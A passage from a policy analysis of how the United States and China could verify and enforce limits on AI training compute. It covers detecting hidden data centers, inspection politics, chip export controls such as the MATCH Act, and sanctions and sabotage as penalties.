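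The count also covers only who owns the chips, not where they are, and its Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents would have become 2.6 million if their share of the total had stayed the same.

Governments could do better than this, because they can demand sales records, while Epoch AI has to estimate sales. They would not have to ask many companies. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

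### Electricity records at home and abroad

Koopmanschap and Barten see little chance of spotting a 0.1-megawatt site from its power use, because it would blend in with millions of ordinary American businesses. Parshall (2026) is more optimistic in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Parshall's November study estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts.

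The timing of the load narrows the search further, because most businesses use much less power at night, while a training run continues around the clock. Parshall looked for buildings whose average load was more than 90% of their peak in a typical month. Among buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only 6 of 796 in a metered sample were that steady, and a model designed to represent the whole country contained almost none.

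- American commercial buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts: about 492,000.
- Share with a very steady load, in the metered sample: 6 ÷ 796 = 0.75%.
- Buildings to visit: 492,000 × 0.0075 = about 3,700.

The American workplace safety agency conducts about 30,000 inspections a year, so 3,700 visits would be manageable. The sample was not random, though, so the true number could be quite different.

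Utilities already find loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to help them find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of the growers' sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. This example slightly overstates how well the method would work for data centers, because stolen power leaves a gap in a utility's accounts and a hidden data center could pay for its power.

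Parshall's result applies to a government that trusts its own country's grid data. It would help the US government catch an American company or a criminal group, but would help much less against the Chinese government, whose state-owned utilities would supply the figures. Scher and colleagues think electricity data would be easier to share than most intelligence because it is less sensitive, but the recipient would still have to believe it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

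A government with good records might find undeclared sites as small as about 25 kilowatts on its own territory, whereas a foreign government relying on satellites might miss anything below 10 megawatts, 400 times as much.

### What people and paperwork add

Spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors could help find hidden data centers. Scher and Thiergart think these could all be ready in less than a year, far sooner than most instruments for monitoring chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also proposes using suppliers' records, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips.

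Small sites also leave fewer of these traces. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million at $30,000 each, and a purchase that large involves banks, shippers and several layers of management. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million. Parshall estimates one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, or about 625 repairs at the larger site and six at the smaller one.

Suppose that each person who knows about a secret site has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others.

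- Chance that at least one of 100 people reports it: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.
- Chance that at least one of 10 people does: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

The 2% figure is invented, and the real one would vary widely between countries. It might be close to zero where a whistleblower faces a long prison sentence and no newspaper would print the story. An American violation would probably leak sooner than a Chinese one, so the United States has reason to want stronger technical checks than China needs.

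Nuclear inspectors have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. They look for secret facilities by combining voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with their own limited information, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). AI inspectors could similarly compare a tip with satellite images and power records before asking to visit a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends combining methods in this way because no single one is foolproof.

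### The floor in FLOP

Deliberate concealment lowers the odds of detecting a data center of any size. A government breaking a treaty would certainly try to hide its site, though a company that had failed to register one might not. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Diverting 100,000 would also be conspicuous in China, since that is about 9% of the H100-equivalents Epoch AI attributed to Chinese customers at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten say their conclusions about concealment are very uncertain because they did not study it in depth.

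With the same assumptions as before, a site at the satellite floor could do a great deal of training:

- One H100 in a year: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.26 × 10²² FLOP.
- 10,000 H100s in a year: 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An undetected site of this size could therefore complete about 126 runs a year at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, or twice as many with lower-precision arithmetic. To find every site that could reach the ceiling within a year, inspectors would have to detect clusters as small as 80 H100s, which draw roughly 0.1 megawatts. Governments with trustworthy power records might be able to find clusters that small among their own companies, but nobody could find them by satellite in an uncooperative rival country.

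The same site would need almost eight years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it would be little threat to that limit. But a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could reach it in less than ten months. Even the higher ceiling therefore depends on intelligence agencies being able to find the largest hidden sites.

The smallest data center that satellites can detect will also be capable of more computing over time, because cooling equipment indicates how much power a site uses, not how much computing it does. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could do about four times as much computing as one built today.

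An agreement could prevent this by tracking every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would then need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach those sites afterwards. The longer governments wait to start, the larger that search would be. At the current rate of growth, one more year of delay adds more untracked computing power than all previous years combined.

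## Would Washington and Beijing accept inspection?

Inspectors cannot count chips, attach meters or search a suspicious building in another country without that country's permission. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to admit the other's inspectors to an AI data center. Both have secrets to protect. They also disagree about how strong each country should be under a limit, which inspection cannot settle. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged in September that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

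### Who would stay ahead

Beijing would see a limit as containment if it froze the American lead, while Washington would see it as surrender if it let China catch up. Friedman thinks Plan A, which would slow AI and publish the research, doesn't solve this problem. China would gain access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make.

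Better inspections would not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a deal could fix the American lead at any number of months.

- Washington will sign only if it keeps a lead of at least six months.
- Beijing will sign only if the lead is no more than three months.

No lead in AI would satisfy both Washington and Beijing, even if cheating were impossible. A deal is possible only if at least one government changes its mind about what it will accept. Fear of a catastrophe might bring about that change, and supporters of Plan A expect Chinese leaders to take superintelligence more seriously as the danger becomes obvious. Friedman replies that those leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that China controls to stronger AI under an agreement that exposes Chinese research and weakens the Communist Party's hold on power.

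The agreement would also have to survive changes in technology and leadership. Friedman notes that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

China also wants to help write the rules. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to Chinese state television, warned that standards written under American leadership without Chinese participation would struggle to win acceptance. It was more positive about two measures that would not lock in any country's position in the AI race: an incident channel and keeping AI from terrorists. It called these "low-hanging fruit".

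*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a bargain that would not change which country is ahead. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Both would be less likely to be surprised by the other. But a government that expects a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, and Trump's remarks about winning the race suggest that he may expect this.

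### Salib's threat of throttling

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October 2026 article by Salib and Simon Goldstein, starts from the same obstacle, which is that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that the deal must therefore be mutual, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get Beijing to negotiate.

In the example above, a threat works by making Beijing worse off without a deal. If China expected to fall 18 months behind without an agreement, it might accept one that left it six months behind. Whether the threat is believable depends on what Washington would throttle.

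Threatening to restrict ordinary trade looks like a poor choice for Washington, because its earlier tariffs did not work. China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The Cato Institute's *The ‘No Headline’ China-US Summit Was Very Revealing* concludes that China fought Trump's tariffs to a stalemate.

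Chips and chipmaking equipment are a better choice. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says that effective economic pressure requires the country imposing it to need the product less than the target does. The United States meets that condition for advanced chipmaking equipment. A threat to cut off finished chips is weaker, because Chinese customs officials are already turning them away.

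Washington also restricts much of this trade already, so it may get more from offering relief than from threatening new controls. A threat helps secure a deal only if China believes the pressure will stop when it agrees, and the Blackwell ban in the defense bill would make that harder to promise. Salib is probably right that China needs both a reason to sign and a deal it can regard as equal. Congress is working on measures that would add pressure, but nobody in Washington with the power to offer an equal deal has done so.

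### Chinese distrust of American chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip that Washington had only just allowed back on sale. A back door is a hidden function that lets an outsider get into a device or control it. The CAC cited calls in Congress to put tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door that would allow remote access or control.

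The regulator published no technical evidence for the allegation, but Nvidia could not easily disprove it. It is much easier for a company to show that a chip has a certain function than to show that no function is hidden among its billions of transistors.

Beijing had an economic motive as well, because it wanted China to supply itself, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out.

The more powerful H200 got a similar reception. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case in August 2026. Each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. In September, Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking licensed H200s.

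The supply then stopped on the American side. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed products from the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

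Either fear of hidden functions or a desire to save the home market for Huawei would explain why Beijing keeps most H200s out of the mainland, and it probably has both motives. A treaty that let Chinese engineers help design and inspect a chip might ease the fear of spying, but it would not address Beijing's desire for Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

### How a tracking law could get in the way

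The Chip Security Act, now part of the defense bill, could make Chinese distrust worse. The CAC's 2025 complaint was about a proposal, but if the bill passes, Chinese officials will be able to cite an American law that requires exported chips to have some means of verification. Representative Foster's planned bill would require a chip to have a license to operate, which would come close to the remote shutdown the CAC described.

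When the United States checks a chip's location for export enforcement, it can choose the servers that signal the chip, decide which replies look suspicious and keep the results. The technical problem is that a treaty would need both governments to control those steps. If Chinese engineers first encountered the location check as an American enforcement tool, they would have good reason to distrust it in a treaty, even with new firmware.

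Avellar sees more promise in export checks, which would verify where a chip is, who is using it and what for, and thinks they could help monitor future international agreements. Washington would learn useful lessons from running such a system, for instance about false alarms. Site visits and chip registers could carry over to a treaty fairly easily, but secret keys that only one side trusts would not.

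One way around the problem is to keep the two systems separate. American export officials could use location signals, while a treaty relied on network taps and meters that each country built for itself. Washington could also apply its tracking rule to chips in the United States as well as abroad, though this would fit poorly with the rule's purpose of stopping smuggling.

### American worries about espionage and cheating

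To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may ask how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley points out that the answers also reveal how fast a country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival government could keep those reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

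A government that fears spying may provide less data. The other side then knows less about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means the monitoring system should separate the finding on whether a country is complying from all other information, and let that country check what was collected and kept.

Part of the technology for inspecting AI without exposing private data already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organization without revealing the data to one another. This privacy also protects the inspector, because a test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon may contain dangerous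 information, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

Harack thinks such methods are probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on them for state secrets. The proposed answer is a secure, neutral data center that both sides oversee. Each country would still run its work in its own data centers, and only the later checks would take place at the neutral site. The two governments would have to agree on where to put it and who may enter.

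Agreeing on inspection of military computing would be even harder. If an agreement exempted military sites, a government could move its forbidden training there. If it covered them, each military would have to let its main rival look at some of its most sensitive work. Chan told Congress that Chinese military and security agencies have long sought AI for offense as well as defense. American officials would therefore be unlikely to accept a blanket exemption for China, or to give up their own.

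American critics also doubt that China would keep its word. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, they accuse Beijing of a long history of deception over arms control and military communications, and expect it to use AI talks to complain about export controls. The 2020 Phase One trade deal is a mixed precedent. China bought far fewer American goods than it had promised, but *Chips and Soybeans* credits the deal with improving some Chinese policies and regulations.

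Beijing can make a similar complaint, because Washington left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Such distrust is a reason for inspections, but inspections cannot assure a government that the other side will stay in the agreement after an election or a change of policy.

### A joint paper on verification

Some American and Chinese scholars are already working on the problem together. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of 12 from China, the United States and other countries. They use lessons from past cooperation to consider what the two countries could and could not verify about AI.

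They start by turning a broad goal, such as "We develop AI safely," into a claim that someone can check, such as "this data center did no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in March." They then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The examples and likely objections below apply those categories to tools that other researchers have proposed.

| Approach | Example | What a government might object to |
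|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors visit a site or audit its records | People remember what they see |
| Proof | A cryptographic record shows that a run stayed below a limit | The computer that produced the record may be compromised |
| Infrastructure | Taps or meters monitor a data center | A rival may have hidden something in the device |

Combining hardware monitoring with inspections makes political as well as technical sense. Even if China would not trust an American chip and the United States would not admit Chinese auditors every week, both might accept a jointly tested meter and a few visits a year.

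Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could happen. Some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. Shih and colleagues also want research and development that both sides can trust, which is sensible after the H20 dispute. The paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a framework, but it doesn't commit either government to using one.

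At least one other Chinese expert wants something similar. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua's security center, favors proving safety without exposing a model's parameters or a company's trade secrets.

### Lessons from nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections while preparing for war with each other, so hostility alone doesn't rule out inspections. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on what inspectors would count, how much time they would have and what else they would see.

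No instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous in the way that inspectors can measure nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles or weigh uranium, and they can sometimes use radiation to distinguish weapons that look alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the two as identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off.

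Chemical weapons may be a better comparison because chips are easier to count than dangerous abilities. Ansari sees a strong parallel between tracking chips and the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Factories use many precursors to make harmless products, just as data centers use chips for harmless work. Ansari also cites Baker's view that, with enough preparation, verifying AI would be no harder than the nuclear checks that succeeded. But better training methods let the same chip produce a more capable model over time, whereas the amount of poison a kilogram of precursor can make stays the same.

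A bigger difference is that AI inspectors would have less time. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of weapons-ready material within about a month. A large cluster could exceed MIRI's low ceiling on training compute in days, and somebody could copy the finished model before inspectors arrived.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a government would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. In the paper's main example, one country starts six months behind the other, and both countries' stocks of chips keep growing even though they have agreed not to build more capable models.

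- At the start, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader.
- After 24 months, it would need only 5.74, because it would have many more chips.
- Below 6.89 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. The pause reaches that point after 18.9 months.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but halving the cost of monitoring in the example would extend the workable period to only 31.8 months. Doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the first day.

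The dates depend on assumed values for each country and on compute growing fourfold a year. Growth at Epoch AI's latest estimate of 2.6-fold would make the dates later, as would a cap on new chips. On the other hand, Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets a government might lose.

In the model, if the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Parity in compute might persuade Beijing to sign, but it would also require stricter inspections, which both governments would find harder to accept.

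Inspection is harder to accept when a facility has civilian uses. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible by satellite. Daley contrasts it with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a building full of a company's trade secrets. A large enough data center is as conspicuous as a silo, but an inspector who goes inside may see the work of thousands of innocent customers.

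Even with good instruments, governments must decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley points out that the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

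An AI agreement could fail in the same way if opponents treated every imaginable method of cheating as proof that verification was impossible. Negotiators could bargain over several features of inspection, though. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) compare arms-control agreements by the number of inspection mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, whether the parties or an outside body do the inspecting, and whether visits are automatic or need a request. A government that refused frequent visits might still accept a few thorough ones by a joint team.

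### Acts that would show willingness

Statements are easy to make, but the two governments have not yet published the same one. After the May summit, Beijing formally announced an AI dialogue while Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The reverse happened with the November promise about military decisions, which Washington announced without a matching statement from Beijing. A joint presidential statement, which the Center for American Progress has proposed, would at least commit both governments to the same wording. If it named a slowdown as a possibility, officials and companies would have a reason to start planning for one. Beijing has so far dismissed the American industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering, Stan reported in September.

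Joint testing of verification methods would be better evidence that the two governments would accept inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that verification research is well suited to cooperation between rivals. The Group of Scientific Experts, a nuclear precedent, spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Governments could follow its example without first settling which country stays ahead in AI, but AI is advancing too quickly for them to take two decades.

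Several other steps would cost a government enough to make its intentions clearer:

- Each country could open one declared civilian data center to the other's engineers for a trial with agreed limits on what they may see.
- Beijing could say what evidence would satisfy it that a foreign chip has no back door, and let Chinese and outside experts test one together.
- Washington could offer to relax a particular export control in return for a particular inspection, with the right to reverse the concession if China broke its promise.
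- Both militaries could add AI to the agenda of their existing maritime talks and defense hotline, as IAPS suggests.

Changing the law would be the most convincing sign that either government would accept inspection, but neither has proposed doing so. American AI companies own their data centers, so a president who promised access to Chinese inspectors would probably need Congress to authorize it, and a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. China's leaders could order a company to cooperate much more easily, but they would have to let foreigners examine sites that China's secrecy rules now protect.

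## Who could enforce chip rules across borders?

Without a treaty, chip rules that cross borders depend on national export laws, and American laws matter most. These laws work well against companies that need American technology, including nearly every firm that makes advanced chips. They work less well against companies that rent chips out, and poorly against the Chinese government.

### One chip in four jurisdictions

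Nvidia might design a chip in California that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A distributor could then sell it to a data center in Malaysia, and an AI company in Shenzhen could rent it over the internet.

| Step | Local law | What American law covers | Where American law stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design in California | American | The design, and who may receive it | It applies in full |
| Manufacture in Taiwan | Taiwanese | The finished chip, because American tools helped make it | American agents cannot search the factory |
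| Sale in Malaysia | Malaysian | Resale to China, which needs an American license | Malaysian courts need not enforce it |
| Rental from Shenzhen | Malaysian for the data center, Chinese for the customer | The chip, but traditionally not time on it | The customer never receives a chip |

Other governments can fill some of these gaps with their own laws. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. A month later Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The Malaysian permit would cover chips shipped to Shenzhen but not the rental, because the rented chip stays in Malaysia and only data crosses the border.

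### How American law applies to a Taiwanese factory

The United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Ordinary export rules cover goods that leave the United States. This rule also covers goods made elsewhere if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. If these goods are on the control list and are going to a restricted country or company, the seller needs an American license, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

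Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because designers use software from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys, and factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

The rule can be powerful. In 2020 the United States extended it to more of the chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Seagate, a disk-drive maker run from California, kept selling drives to Huawei after its competitors had stopped. It sold about $1.1 billion worth, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

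But the rule relies on companies to know their customers. TSMC later made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, and in 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a matching piece of silicon inside. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Government officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these pieces and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's 910C processor uses two, so they were enough for up to a million 910Cs. American law covered every piece, but it had no effect until analysts took a processor apart.

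Allied governments matter to enforcement because most of the evidence is on their territory. American officials can fine a foreign company or deny it American technology, but they usually need local police to search an office or seize a server.

### The MATCH Act

Congress wants to use the same rule against allied makers of chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) is in the negotiated defense bill. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the act might be postponed until 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that by that evening Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

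China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, but its factories can make fairly advanced chips with an older type, called deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, by printing the same layer several times. In the past, Washington tightened its own rules on such equipment first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. Congress has decided that this grace period is over, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

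Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the bill's two main restrictions. One would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China. The other would apply to every factory of five Chinese chipmakers: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Foreign companies could no longer supply these factories with equipment, repairs or technical support, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that a countrywide ban is harder to evade than a list of companies, because a listed company can buy through a front company.

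Allies would have a chance to act first:

1. Once the act became law, American agencies would immediately have to press allied governments to adopt countrywide controls, or policies with "the same practical effect", in the words of the Senate text published by the U.S. Congress.
2. The allies would have 150 days.
3. If talks were making real progress, four American departments could jointly certify this and allow another 90 days.
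4. Otherwise, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule.

If Trump signed the bill on 31 December, the first deadline would be 30 May 2027 and any extension would end in late August. These terms come from the bills members introduced in April and from summaries of those bills, and the negotiators may have changed some of the terms.

Cutting off repairs may matter more than cutting off sales, since Chinese factories already own many DUV machines. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that the machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them. It thinks the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That depends on how quickly Chinese engineers learn to do the work and how many spare parts they have stored.

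Allied governments are angry about the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would expand export controls on chipmaking equipment. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must discuss export controls and not impose them unilaterally, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The Dutch government calls the bill unacceptable overreach. China provides about 20% of sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, and JPMorgan estimates that the controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. A senior European official said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative.

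ChinaTalk lists the penalties a defiant company could face: fines, seizure of its assets and loss of American technology. Washington could cripple ASML by cutting off its light sources, which come from a subsidiary in San Diego. But that would be very hard to do, because TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips. Fines are a more believable threat. ASML would probably obey the American rule to protect the rest of its business, even if the Dutch government objected, but overriding that objection would leave Washington with less goodwill when it needed Dutch inspectors.

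### The accord with nine governments

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity relies on cooperation instead. The United States signed it on 15 November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make AI supply chains more secure. Seven countries launched the initiative in December 2025, and its founding declaration had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026).

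Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration and the State Department's account of it. The signatories promise to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include components, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets. Five proposed working groups would put these commitments into practice.

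That call for enforcement could help with chips, because Singapore and the Gulf states resell or host many of them. But the declaration creates neither a common list of controlled technologies nor binding limits on exports to China, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. A government could therefore sign it and still allow every sale it allows now.

Of the four places in the chip's journey, only the United States signed. Taiwan, which makes the chip, and Malaysia, which hosts it, did not. The Netherlands was expected to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. Some EU members, however, worried that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit their own technology policy.

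A related project could help detect illegal resale. In August the State Department invited bids for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in funding. The system would compare customs declarations, manifests and shipping records to find suspicious shipments. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026).

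In China, 科技日报's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) shares the foreign ministry's complaint about exclusive groups. Chinese officials may well see any inspection system that results from the accord as exclusive too.

### Rented, resold and older chips

Renting is an attractive way around export controls because the customer doesn't have to smuggle anything. A 10²⁶-FLOP training run takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization. With an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

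- Cost of renting: 69 million × $2 = about $140 million.
- Cost of buying 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each: $300 million.

The defense bill's license requirement for remote access would make such rentals much riskier for an American cloud company, which has to obey American law wherever its data centers are. The US government has less direct power over a Malaysian company, but the Commerce Department can refuse to license the additional chips that company will want next year. Identifying the customer is a harder problem. A company in Shenzhen could rent through a subsidiary in Singapore, or through a reseller that buys time from several data centers. If investigators discovered this only after training had finished, the customer would already have downloaded the model.

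Host governments want American chips, but they also want investment from Chinese customers, and some would like a second supplier. Techkoll reported on 9 December that Malaysia was building two national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. If the Chinese system improves, Malaysia will have less to fear from an American threat to cut off supply.

Companies that bought chips years ago still need a license under American law to resell them to China, but possibly nobody knows where the chips are. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, all the chips in use today will account for less than 6% of the total in three years (1 ÷ 2.6³ = 5.7%). That would make old chips less of a threat to an American lead, but a large enough hidden cluster of them could still exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling.

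### Chips made in China

A Chinese company that makes its own AI chips needs no export license. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. On paper, a 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed:

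- Planned output in H100-equivalents: 600,000 × 0.8 = 480,000.
- Share of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count: 2.4%.

That figure leaves out other Chinese designers. It was also a plan, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could have kept Huawei from meeting it. But even if Huawei made only half as many as planned, it would have enough for 24 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each easily able to exceed MIRI's ceiling.

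The Institute for Progress estimated that China would need about four years to catch up in chip production, assuming that American output stood still. American output is growing quickly, so China would probably need longer. Chinese production therefore won't threaten the American lead soon, but it is already well above the level an agreement could ignore.

Washington has tried to apply the foreign direct product rule to these chips as well. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend processors, the family that includes the 910C, could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who enforced or helped to enforce the American measures might be violating Chinese law. The American warning has no practical force inside China, but a data center in Malaysia could break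 American law by running Ascend processors and risk punishment in China by removing them to comply.

The MATCH Act could reduce Chinese chip production by depriving factories of machines and repairs, but it would not provide a way to count the chips they still made.

### What could follow a proven violation

Suppose the United States and China agreed to a limit and inspectors proved that one of them had broken it. A penalty would have to outweigh what the violator gained by cheating and come soon enough to matter.

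Cutting off chips would be a severe penalty for a country such as Malaysia, which makes no advanced AI chips, but a weak one for China, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. An agreement could strengthen the penalty by allowing larger sales to China while it complied. But China could stockpile the chips before cheating, and would have good reason to if it expected the supply to end.

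Governments could instead freeze a violator's assets, bar its companies from using dollars or stop buying its goods. Sanctions can hurt a company badly, but a large country can retaliate. In October 2025 Beijing announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed its permission to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. Beijing suspended the rule for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. If either the United States or China considered sanctioning the other for a secret training run, it would have to expect similar retaliation.

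A treaty body could make a penalty look less like one rival punishing another, but the United States and China would both want a veto. Even without vetoes, international bodies are slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards in September 2005, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. In those 15 months, a violator with 10,000 H100s could complete more than 150 training runs at MIRI's compute ceiling. A treaty body would be more useful against smaller countries, if Washington and Beijing agreed that a violation had occurred.

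A government can sabotage a rival's AI project without anyone's agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on such sabotage. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a government made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled a training run, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data center. The threat of sabotage should deter every government from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in roughly this position. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centers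 away from cities.

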